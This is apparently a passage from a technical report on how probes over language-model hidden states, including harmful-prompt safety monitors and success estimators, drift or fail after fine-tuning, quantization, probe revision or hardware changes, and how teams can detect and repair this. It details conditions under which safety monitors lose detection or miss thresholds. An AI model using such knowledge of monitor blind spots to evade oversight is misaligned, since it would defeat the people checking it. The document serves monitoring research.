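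Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of models. At a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 56% of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates required no labels. In 163 audits where the models disagreed too often for that, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when inputs were labelled regardless of whether the models disagreed on them. The method detected 98.6% of deliberately introduced accuracy losses of at least 2 points. But none of the updates involved free-form answers. Of the pairs, 715 were simple classifiers trained on fixed features, and the other 70 were fine-tuned language models of at most 1.4 billion parameters that performed classification.

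The guarantee also requires that both versions process the same inputs, that those inputs be a representative and stable sample, and that the decision to label an input not depend on its outcome. Labeling mainly the cases that users complained about would violate the last condition. Most importantly for drift, the loss must depend only on the answer and the correct label.

A signal can change while every answer stays the same, as in Case A of the earlier example. DISCERN would find no disagreement and certify the update without labels. The certificate would be correct about accuracy but would not show the rise in accepted failures. A revised probe is an even clearer case because it changes the signal without changing the model's answers.

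The idea does carry over to some signal comparisons if both versions read the same finished attempts. The outcomes are then identical, and the team can treat "accept" and "review" as the answers. Only attempts that cross the threshold can change the number of errors, so only those need grading. For average calibration, the outcome cancels completely:

$$(S_{\text{new}} - Y) - (S_{\text{old}} - Y) = S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}.$$

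The team can measure this change without labels, although it needs outcomes to find out which version is closer to the truth.

For losses that depend on the signal's value, Balachandran proves a weaker result that replaces the disagreement rate with the average distance between the two signals. The change in Brier score, for example, is at most twice that distance. In Case A, the signal moved by 0.1 on every task, so the bound is 0.20, but the Brier score changed by 0.01. The bound is valid but too loose to be useful, and because the signal moved on every task, the team cannot skip any tasks. The result does not directly cover AUROC or binned calibration error, because neither is an average of losses for individual attempts.

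Even the weaker result fails with fresh attempts, because its proof assumes that both versions have the same correct label, and here each version produces its own outcome. In Case B, where the candidate improved and the signal stayed the same, a rule that looked only for changes in the signal would certify the update without labels. The team could skip grading a task if both versions wrote the same patch and gave it the same signal, but two language models seldom write identical code. The team will therefore usually have to grade the full sample when the versions make fresh attempts at open-ended tasks.

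## New checkpoints and fine-tuning: what the experiments found

Few experiments have trained a success probe on one version of a model and tested it on the next. Most of the evidence on updates comes from probes for harmful prompts. In most of these experiments, an update changed the overall level of the scores more than their ranking, although in one large benchmark the ranking often got worse too.

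### Success probes on later checkpoints

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* contains the most direct test. The researchers had pre-training checkpoints of OLMo3-7B and Apertus-8B answer questions from six benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge, eight times each. They trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the model's hidden states on the question, before it began to answer. They then applied the probe unchanged to later checkpoints and compared its predictions with those checkpoints' own success rates, which makes this a fresh-attempt comparison.

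The probe is a small neural network whose layers each read one layer of the model. On OLMo3-7B after 800,000 training steps, it reached an AUROC of 0.789, while linear probes reached 0.581. AUROC here is the chance, averaged over the six benchmarks, that a probe gives a higher prediction to a question the model solves at least half the time than to one it solves less often.

| Model | Probe fitted at step | Tested at step | AUROC where fitted | AUROC where tested | Refitted probe, where tested |
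|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-7B | 200,000 | 800,000 | 0.764 | 0.763 | 0.789 |
| OLMo3-7B | 200,000 | 1,400,000 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| OLMo3-7B | 800,000 | 1,400,000 | 0.789 | 0.768 | 0.771 |
| Apertus-8B | 400,000 | 800,000 | 0.781 | 0.716 | 0.727 |
| Apertus-8B | 400,000 | 2,627,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.786 |
| Apertus-8B | 2,000,000 | 2,627,000 | 0.771 | 0.766 | 0.786 |

The earliest OLMo probe lost only about 0.02 over another 1.2 million steps, and refitting would have improved it by about 0.03. The earliest Apertus probe did worst at 800,000 steps, but a probe fitted at that checkpoint did little better, so most of the dip came from the checkpoint rather than the probe's age. The numerical predictions got worse faster than the ranking. By the final checkpoint, the same Apertus probe had lost only 0.04 in AUROC, despite the large rise in squared error described earlier.

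The researchers conclude that how hidden states relate to correctness does not depend on specific weight values. Question difficulty is a simpler explanation for the probe's transfer between checkpoints. A question that is hard after 200,000 steps is usually still hard after 1.4 million, so a probe that recognised hard questions would transfer well without tracking anything about any particular checkpoint. Transfer also depends on the probe's design. The score of an alternative that added trained adapter weights to the model itself fell from 0.674 at 200,000 steps to 0.568 at the final OLMo checkpoint.

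Since these checkpoints came from stable training runs, the researchers also damaged one on purpose. They added random noise, scaled to the weights' typical size, to the weights of the 800,000-step OLMo checkpoint and measured the actual and predicted success rates over all six benchmarks.

| Checkpoint | Actual success rate | Mean prediction | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.02 |
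| With 10% noise | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.05 |
| With 20% noise | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.16 |

With the stronger noise, the actual success rate fell by 0.21, but the mean prediction fell by only 0.06. The AUROC of the probe fitted on the original checkpoint fell from 0.789 to 0.760. This is close to the reverse of Case B, because the model got worse and the signal hardly moved. The researchers regard the probe as a warning of serious degradation that takes little compute, and the predictions did fall each time the model got worse. But a team that read the mean prediction of 0.456 as a success rate would have overestimated the damaged model's success rate by more than half.

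Linear probes can do much better when they read the hidden state at the moment the model commits to an answer. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, studied tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software. Their probe uses the hidden state just before the model writes a parameter to predict whether the value will match a reference answer. Its AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the probability the model assigned to its own tokens.

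At the next training checkpoint, the probe's AUROC was 0.982. If the researchers refitted the probe for that checkpoint, this shows that the model still contained the information, but not that the old probe could still detect it. Across model sizes, and before and after fine-tuning, the AUROC stayed between 0.93 and 0.99. The probe was less accurate outside the dataset, model and sampling temperature it was trained for, so Yu and colleagues train a separate probe for each domain. They also use the probe scores to select training data, and training on that data can change what a score means.

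### A coding reward and a probe for stored information

In the clearest comparison of frozen and refitted probes during reinforcement learning, Ravulapalli and Chadha gave a model prompts that pair several names with tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. Their probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question and identifies the right task. It does not measure success or harm. They tracked the probe across public checkpoints of a model that its developers had trained with a reward for correct code.

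The frozen probe's accuracy fell with each checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. In another analysis of this kind of training, the model's own recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, while a refitted probe showed no detectable trend. Because the results for refitted probes differ, it is unclear how much information the training removed. The raw measurements are not yet public.

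A coding agent's success probe might degrade in the same way, since such agents are commonly improved with reinforcement learning on code. But the correct task in these prompts is the same at every checkpoint, whereas training on code is supposed to change how often the model's code works. So the experiment shows that this training can make an old probe stale, but not how well a success probe would match the new outcomes.

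### Duan's benchmark of safety probes

Duan ran the largest test of frozen probes, all of which were safety monitors that read prompts. The four monitors detected harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among similar safe ones. Duan fitted linear probes at six layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using five random subsamples of the training data for each, and then applied them unchanged after up to twelve kinds of update. Duan planned 2,880 cells, each a combination of model, monitor, layer, subsample and update, but completed only 2,520 because some quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available.

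Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so it takes less computing power to run. The other updates were adapters for general instructions, safety and removing personal data. Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 and an operational failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
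|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adapter run alongside the model | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter trained on a 4-bit model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

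The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning held when Duan set the threshold for a big drop anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07. Fewer than 7% of quantization cells had a big drop, compared with more than 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. The exact percentages are less certain than one might expect from the number of cells, because the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight trained adapters, four for each model, and merging six of those adapters into their models produced nearly identical results.

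The frequency of big drops varied as much between monitors as between updates. Big drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests among lookalikes. The personal-data probes also started from the lowest median AUROC, 0.848, so a smaller drop was enough for them to count as failures. Duan notes that two of the seven fine-tuning conditions retrained the models on text containing personal data, which may have changed the part of the hidden state that those probes used.

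AUROC understated the damage at strict thresholds. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the share detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 0.10. For high-stakes situations, the drops were 0.014 and 0.117. A monitor limited to very few false alarms depends on the top of the ranking, which contributes little to AUROC.

Refitting the probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC across 42 cells, so the information was still in the hidden states, but the old probes no longer decoded it correctly. In 12 cells, Duan also found that AUROC fell by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt and by 0.082 for probes that read the response. The larger drop may be more relevant to success probes, which often read the response as the model writes it, but it comes from a small sample and does not concern success.

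Some of the damage could be predicted before testing the updated model. Duan trained predictors on features such as the layer, the type of update and the probe's original accuracy, and compared them with lookup tables of average losses. For a family of updates absent from the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, against 0.58 for the best lookup table. For an unseen model, it was 0.67 against 0.64, a margin too small to meet Duan's criterion for success. Such predictions can help a team decide which probes to test first, but the team still needs to run the tests.

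### Thresholds that fail while the ranking holds

Shire and Kim tested how often real updates cause the kind of threshold failure seen in Case A. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model without changing the probe or the threshold. They studied 16 updates between public checkpoints, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 results. A 1% threshold set on 1,000 harmless prompts depends on about ten of them, so they repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits and averaged the results.

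| Update | False positives after ÷ before | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to Instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to Instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
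| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row is the update mentioned earlier, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the separate splits.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 results. In the last row, the probe raised fewer false alarms but missed most harmful prompts. Its detection rate fell from 0.738 to 0.365, with almost no change in AUROC. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had become stale.

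The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten results, fell by more than half in one and changed less in seven. Eight of those ten were among the first nine results, most of which involved turning a base model into an assistant. The other nine results covered updates to existing assistants and individual stages of post-training. Shire and Kim caution against attributing the difference to the kind of update, because they gave the first group of models raw text and most of the second group their usual chat templates. They also chose only the second group by a rule fixed in advance. Changing the hardware alone had almost no effect on the rates.

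The failure also occurred when a small neural network replaced the linear probe. The network's false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the first nine results, compared with eight for the linear probe.

They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 themselves, training one adapter on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and others on safety data. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate across layers typically missed its target by a factor of 1.6 with the Alpaca adapter and about 10 with an adapter trained on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The error peaked at 25 steps for both adapters. Each adapter was trained only once, so these factors could vary between runs. Still, the number of training steps would have been a poor guide to which update needed a new threshold.

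### The mean-and-spread account

Shire and Kim explain most of these changes by two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the scores on harmless prompts. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be their values before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ their values afterwards. The account assumes that a prompt with score $S$ before the update has the score

$$\tilde S = \mu_1 + (S-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

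after it. The predicted false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts for which $\tilde S$ reaches the old threshold.

If harmless prompts' scores followed a normal distribution, a threshold that 1% of them exceed would lie 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Raising every harmless score by 1.3 standard deviations would leave the threshold only 1.03 above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts would cross it. Increasing the spread by 30% with the same mean would raise the rate to 3.7%, and lowering every score by 0.9 standard deviations would reduce it to 0.06%. If harmful prompts' scores shift by the same amount as harmless ones, the AUROC cannot change. In the Mistral conversion, both groups' scores moved up, which is why the probe detected more harmful prompts and also raised more false alarms.

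The researchers registered their predictions in their own repository before they had any test scores for the second group of updates. The full account matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, which included several layers for each update. The change in the mean alone matched 46. Many of the rates had hardly changed, so they were easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full account matched 17 and the change in the mean alone matched nine. The account explains the changes rather than forecasting them, because it uses the updated model's scores on the same prompts.

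The account also explains why a looser threshold can look more stable than it is. With a 5% target, only five of the 18 false-positive rates doubled or more. Under the normal distribution, the shift that turns 1% into 15% would turn 5% into about 37%. The rate would rise by a factor of about 7 instead of 15, but the shift would add more than twice as many false alarms.

Measures of how far the hidden states have moved overall can miss such a shift. In the fine-tuning experiment, the average hidden state for harmless prompts moved by 51 units under the PKU-SafeRLHF adapter after 25 steps and by 29 under the Alpaca adapter, with each coordinate measured in standard deviations. Almost all of this movement was perpendicular to the probe's direction, where it has no effect on the score. Movement along that direction was about 2 units for the safety adapter and less than 0.1 for Alpaca. Between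 Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled.

### Realigning the hidden states or resetting the threshold

Duan repaired stale probes with the maps described earlier, which carry a candidate's hidden states back to its predecessor's and need no labels. In a separate grid of 216 cells, 111 needed repair. The maps repaired all 111 by Duan's standard, which required recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70. They often did much better. Personal-data probes, for example, had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and the best maps brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

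Shire and Kim tried the same kind of repair on probes that had kept their AUROC and so needed no repair by Duan's measure. They fitted maps for 27 updates or adapters and checked whether the false-positive rate at the old threshold came within a factor of 1.5 of its target. General linear maps missed in all 27 cases, and maps that could only rotate and reflect the hidden states missed in 13.

Both findings can be right because they concern different properties. A map that brings the new hidden states close to the old ones on average can restore the order of the scores. But the false-positive rate depends on where the highest 1% of harmless scores fall relative to a fixed threshold, so a team that realigns a probe still has to measure its error rates.

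Resetting the threshold worked better for this purpose. The researchers ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. On other harmless prompts, the false-positive rate then averaged between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine results of the first group. The reset does not restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral conversion on the dataset in the table, detection was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset. It had risen to 79% with the old threshold, mostly because that threshold flagged more prompts of every kind after the update.

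### Distilled and post-trained successors

Probes for harmful prompts can keep their ranking of prompts even after large changes to a model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model. The other was made by distillation, which means fine-tuning on another model's answers, in this case those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

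The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, from sources not used for training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. If nothing else changed, a rotation of 30 degrees would preserve about 87% of the separation that a probe measures along the old direction. The distilled models kept between 88% and 98%, more than rotation alone would predict.

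On this second set, the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were not, and in one case they beat a classifier that saw only the words by just 0.03 in AUROC. Part of what transferred was therefore sensitivity to alarming language, which is in the prompt whichever model processes it. A success probe could likewise remain stable across models because it detects question difficulty.

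### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of metric. Tsatsos and Shire and Kim both found stable rankings, but only the latter tested thresholds set for a target false-positive rate, and most of those failed. The success probes on OLMo3-7B similarly had small losses in AUROC but a large error in the mean prediction on the damaged checkpoint. These results don't show that an update leaves the signal unchanged.

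The choice of metric cannot explain why Duan found so many drops in AUROC itself. The median AUROC loss was 0.037 in Duan's adapter experiments and about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's, and Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the difference. Duan fitted each probe on at most about 600 prompts, while Shire and Kim used 3,200. Duan also counted results at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim chose the best layer before the update. The choice of layers cannot be the main reason, because only two of Shire and Kim's 156 results in the first group, across all the layers they tested, met either of Duan's criteria for damage. The number of training prompts could explain part of the difference, but no experiment has varied that number while keeping the updates the same.

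The kind of update matters too. Three studies with different labels found the largest changes during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a base model learns to imitate example conversations:

- For OLMo-2-7B, Shire and Kim's false-positive rate rose almost sixfold at this stage and by about 5% in each of the next two.
- Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe for stored tasks improved from 0.787 to 0.953 at this stage of the same model and then levelled off.
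- Laubrock found that the models' judgments of human and AI authorship changed during supervised fine-tuning in both models with a checkpoint for every stage.

The first of these results may partly reflect the input format, because supervised fine-tuning also introduced a chat template. The training method alone is not enough to predict how much a frozen probe's accuracy will fall. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos found that checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning had hidden states almost identical to those of their base models, but training with the coding reward lowered the frozen probe's accuracy by 0.15.

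The position at which a probe reads the hidden states may explain some of what remains. Shire and Kim averaged over the words of the prompt, whereas Duan read only the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. When Shire and Kim repeated their second group of tests at the last token, three of the nine results changed category. For example, one update that had raised the false-positive rate now changed it by less than a factor of two, but the probe's AUROC fell by 0.048, close to what Duan defines as a big drop. They also selected the layer again for this test, so the position may not be the only cause.

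Laubrock's experiments suggest why a probe on the last token could be more fragile. They copied hidden states from one checkpoint to another to find where in the prompt a change in behaviour is stored. From the middle layers onwards, copying the states after the text transferred the change in the model's answers, but copying the states of the text itself did not. A probe on the last token therefore reads from the region that post-training altered, while an average over the user's words mostly avoids it. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on safety or success probes.

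### What carries over to success estimates

The arithmetic of thresholds applies to any score, including a success signal (as in Case A), so a stable AUROC is not evidence that a success threshold still works.

Nobody has run Duan's benchmark on success probes, so the finding that 43% to 54% of fine-tuning cells had big drops is weak evidence of how often a success probe would fail. The safety results also leave out the effect of changing outcomes. That effect was large in the noise experiment on OLMo3-7B, where the success rate fell more than three times as much as the predictions did.

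Repairs without new labels are less reliable for the same reason. A team can reset the threshold of a safety probe with 1,000 stored harmless prompts, because their labels stay valid. The labels of stored failed patches stay valid too, but the candidate will fail on different tasks and in different ways, and its new failures may score higher than the stored ones. The team therefore needs verified outcomes for the candidate's own attempts to set a threshold that accepts a chosen share of its failures.

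Matching the old mean and spread can introduce an error. Suppose a candidate's success rate rises from 50% to 70% and its mean signal correctly rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Shifting the scores back to their old mean would make the mean signal 0.2 too low. Even for safety probes, recalculating the mean and spread worked only when the reference prompts had a suitable mix of classes. When Shire and Kim used simulated traffic in which 1% of prompts were harmful, the false-positive rate rose to between 5 and 24 times its target.

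They also cite a study much closer to the case of success estimates. *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* (2026), an anonymous submission, examines probes that predict the errors of vision-language models. By their account, post-training mostly shifted the probes' scores up or down, which preserved the ranking but changed the calibration. The submission also shows that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update. This agrees with Case B, where the drift can be detected only from the outcomes.

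Signals computed from token probabilities need to be tested separately from probes, because post-training can change a model's answers while a probe still finds the same information in its hidden states. Besides the decline in authorship judgments described earlier, Laubrock found that post-training corrected several base models' poor answers about negated statements. Probes could already tell true from false almost perfectly in those base models.

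It also changed how strongly the models responded to being told how common each kind of text was. Base models adjusted their probabilities too little, and most post-trained models adjusted them too much. This change in calibration appeared in judgments about a given text, not about the model's own success, but self-certainty and implicit reward depend on the same output probabilities. A team that uses both a probe and one of these signals should test both after an update, because a good result for one does not show that the other still works.

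## Probe revisions and serving changes

The relation between a signal and outcomes can change even when nobody retrains the model. A team may revise the probe, or serve the same weights on different hardware, at a lower precision or with a new prompt template. Revising the probe changes the signal but not the model or its attempts. A serving change alters the model's computation, so it can change both the hidden states and the attempts.

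### Why two probes give different scores

A logistic probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. This total is the log-odds of the probe's score $S$, $\ln(S/(1-S))$. Two probes can rank all attempts in the same order and still produce different log-odds.

The constant depends on the success rate in the training sample. Suppose that half of the old probe's training attempts succeeded, but 80% of the new probe's did. If the successes in the two samples are alike, and so are the failures, the new probe's log-odds are higher by

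$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} \approx 1.39.$$

A patch that used to score 0.5 now scores 0.8, so a team that kept its threshold at 0.8 would start accepting patches that the old probe rated as 50% likely to work.

A probe's weights depend on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from fitting noise in its training data. A stronger penalty usually pulls scores towards the middle. If it halved every attempt's log-odds, a score of 0.8 would become 0.67, and the team would have to lower its threshold to match. The penalty can also affect conclusions about updates. Shire and Kim compared two ways of mapping an updated model's hidden states back to the old ones for their harmful-prompt probes. With their software's weak default penalty, a map limited to rotation and reflection brought the false-positive rate closer to its target than a general linear map did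 for six of seven updates. With the stronger penalty they had selected, the limited map did so for only two.

Small details of how a team chooses the penalty and layer can also matter. When Shire and Kim kept near-duplicate prompts together during this selection, the choice changed in 10 of 20 cases, although AUROC on the held-out prompts moved by at most 0.0032. For the supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2-7B, the chosen layer changed from 14 to 16, and the measured rise in false positives went from 5.9-fold to 5.5-fold.

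Probe results also vary with the random seed. Shire and Kim fitted five probes per model, each on a different random 80% of the training prompts. For one fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, one probe's AUROC fell by 0.055, which Duan would count as a big drop, but the average change across the five stayed within the limit. A team that had trained only that probe would have reached a different verdict on the update.

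### How much the label budget matters

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* measures the effect of training labels on 20 base models, using between 32 and one million labels per probe. The probes detect false statements, sycophancy and several kinds of harmful content, not success. For probes that judge the truth of statements on Qwen2.5 models, the error $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$ approximately follows

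$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $D$ is the number of labels. With no labels the error is 0.5, which is chance. As labels accumulate it falls towards $E(N)$, the lowest error that this kind of probe can reach on a model of that size. The table gives the AUROC that the formula predicts.

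| Model size | 2,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 7 billion | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

On a 7-billion-parameter model, going from 2,000 to 10,000 labels would therefore raise the AUROC from 0.745 to 0.856 with no change to the model. That rise is larger than most of the update effects in the previous section. The formula's predictions are rough, missing the measured errors by 0.03 on average and 0.115 at worst. Its constants also differ between tasks and model families, and a success probe would need its own.

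The number of labels can determine which probe design looks better. The study compares a linear probe on the last token with a larger probe that reads every layer at every token and has almost thirty times as many weights on a 7-billion-parameter model. The last-token probe needs fewer labels to approach its best performance, but on the Qwen2.5 models the larger probe overtakes it when labels are plentiful. A team that tested a new design on a small labelled sample might therefore reject a probe that would have performed better with the team's full set of labels.

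### Comparing two probes on stored attempts

Because a probe revision leaves the model alone, the team can compare the two probes without making any new attempts.

1. Select stored attempts at tasks that played no part in training either probe or in choosing its layer and penalty. One version of the verifier should have graded them all.
2. Run both probes on the same stored hidden states. If the new probe needs a layer that the team did not save, replay the stored text through the same model in the same serving configuration.
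3. Compare the AUROCs, the calibration and the errors at the threshold, and count the attempts on which the two probes would lead to different decisions.
4. Fit a new threshold, or a map from scores to success rates, on half of the tasks and check it on the other half.
5. Run the new probe on older stored hidden states to rebuild the historical record. If those states no longer exist, mark the date of the revision as a break in the record.

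*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compares two designs of success probe. After a model had written 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem, each probe predicted whether the model's final answer would be correct. A standard linear probe on one layer averaged an AUROC of 0.779 over four models. An "anchored" probe, which reads the angles between the current hidden state and the hidden states of 300 stored examples, reached 0.818 with the same labels. A team that switched to the second design would get an AUROC about 0.04 higher even though its model was no more predictable than before.

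The map in step 4 can put both probes on a common scale, but it cannot make them agree on every attempt. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the old probe's threshold accepted 240 successes and 60 failures. Suppose a better probe accepts 280 successes when the team sets its threshold to accept 60 failures again. The share of patches that skip review then rises from 30% to 34% on the day of the revision, which would look like a change in the model on a chart. The team has to decide whether to keep the number of accepted failures fixed, as here, or to keep the share at 30% and accept fewer failures.

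A new threshold also has sampling error. Shire and Kim calculate that if a team targets a 1% false-positive rate using a sample of 1,000 harmless prompts, the resulting rate has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points. If a team aims to accept 12% of failures and has a sample of 250 failures, the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points.

### When the choice of measure changes the verdict

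Signals that average token probabilities raise a similar problem, because someone has to choose which tokens to average. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) show in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* that this choice can make a large difference. They use "probe" to mean a measure of memorisation based on a model's output, not a classifier on hidden states.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to memorise random strings inside a fixed sentence. They then fine-tuned it on data that contained none of the strings and tested whether it still remembered them. They measured the average surprise (negative log-probability) over the first 20 tokens of the target text and over the 13 tokens of the secret string. As a direct check, they had the model write its most probable answer and looked for the string in it.

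| Case | Change in surprise, first 20 tokens | Change in surprise, secret string | Strings reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on finding items in screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 100% → 88% |
| Fine-tuned on refusals | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% → 100% |
| Strings only partly learned, then screenshots | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% → 0% |

In the first case, the damage was on the last token of the secret, which lies outside the 20-token window. In the second, about 99% of the increase was on the ordinary words before the secret. The third result is ambiguous because the model may only have become more familiar with the format of such strings. Fan and colleagues selected these cases after seeing the results of 34 conditions with three training runs each. The cases therefore show that measures can disagree, but not how often.

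Self-certainty and implicit reward can have the same kind of error. A team that changes from averaging either signal over the first part of an answer to averaging it over the whole answer should treat this as a probe revision and compute both versions on the same stored answers. If the line that determines whether a patch works comes late in the answer, an average over the first part could stay constant while the patches get worse.

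### Rounding, batch size and hardware

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 4s together first gives 1,010. Hidden states come from many long sums, which software on a graphics processor (GPU) often splits differently for different batch sizes (the number of requests the model processes together). One user's hidden states can therefore depend slightly on how many other requests arrive at the same time. A different type of GPU can also change the order of addition.

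Numerical precision determines how large rounding errors are. Of the two common 16-bit formats, fp16 keeps three more binary digits than bf16, which makes its rounding steps eight times finer, but it cannot represent values above 65,504. The 32-bit format fp32 has much finer steps than either.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested how much changes in batch size and numerical precision affect 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not, so they did not estimate success. Khatri trained each probe at a batch size of 4 and one precision, then tested it at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and at the other precisions.

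For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons, and in 74% of them it did not change. Khatri also compared the verdicts on each text before and after the change and found that 0.076% differed. In fp32, changing only the batch size altered none of the 201,960 verdicts, including those read later in the generated text. Each probe was trained with only one seed, so we can't tell from this study whether a 0.47-point change is larger than the difference between two seeds.

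The count of changed verdicts is more informative than accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel. Let $\delta$ be the change in an attempt's score, $T$ the threshold and $f(T)$ the density of scores near it. For small changes that do not depend on the score,

$$\text{share of verdicts that change} \approx f(T)\,\mathbb{E}|\delta|, \qquad \text{net change in the share accepted} \approx f(T)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta].$$

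If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half rise by 0.01 while half fall by 0.01, 1% of verdicts change but the share accepted stays the same. Rounding errors behave much like this. Khatri found that batch size shifted the hidden states in no consistent direction.

The formula also suggests that success probes may be more sensitive to rounding errors than these results imply. Sentiment and spam are easy to classify, so probes for them produce few scores near the threshold. A success probe with an AUROC of 0.75 may produce many more, and the same rounding errors would then change more verdicts.

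A serving change can also break the signal completely. When Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in fp16, some hidden-state values exceeded the format's maximum and the later layers produced no valid numbers. To detect this, engineers should check for invalid values before computing any statistics.

Shire and Kim isolated the effect of hardware by running the same Mistral-7B weights on a V100 and an A100 GPU. The hidden states were identical at only one of 17 layers and differed by as much as 0.156 at the others. But at every layer, the false-positive rate of their harmful-prompt probe on one GPU was between 0.9995 and 1.0029 times its rate on the other, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.000018. Khatri's results cannot isolate the effect of hardware because the two larger models needed a bigger GPU for fp32, so their GPU and precision changed together.

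Shire and Kim had set a strict limit of 0.0001 on differences in the hidden states before the test. When the models exceeded it, they repeated part of their fine-tuning study. They had originally run the base model and the 25-step adapter on the V100 and the longer-trained adapters on the A100, so a difference between short and long training could have come from the hardware. When they ran every version on the A100, none of the verdicts on their advance predictions changed.

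### When the generated text diverges

Rounding has a larger effect when a model generates text. Khatri had the models always choose the most probable next token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model chooses, and the model then continues from different text.

| Serving change | Different first token | Different token at position 20 | Verdicts changed, prompt | Verdicts changed, position 20 |
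|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 2.1% | 25.1% | 0.14% | 3.6% |
| From fp32 to fp16 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| From fp32 to bf16 | 2.6% | 31.7% | 0.12% | 4.4% |

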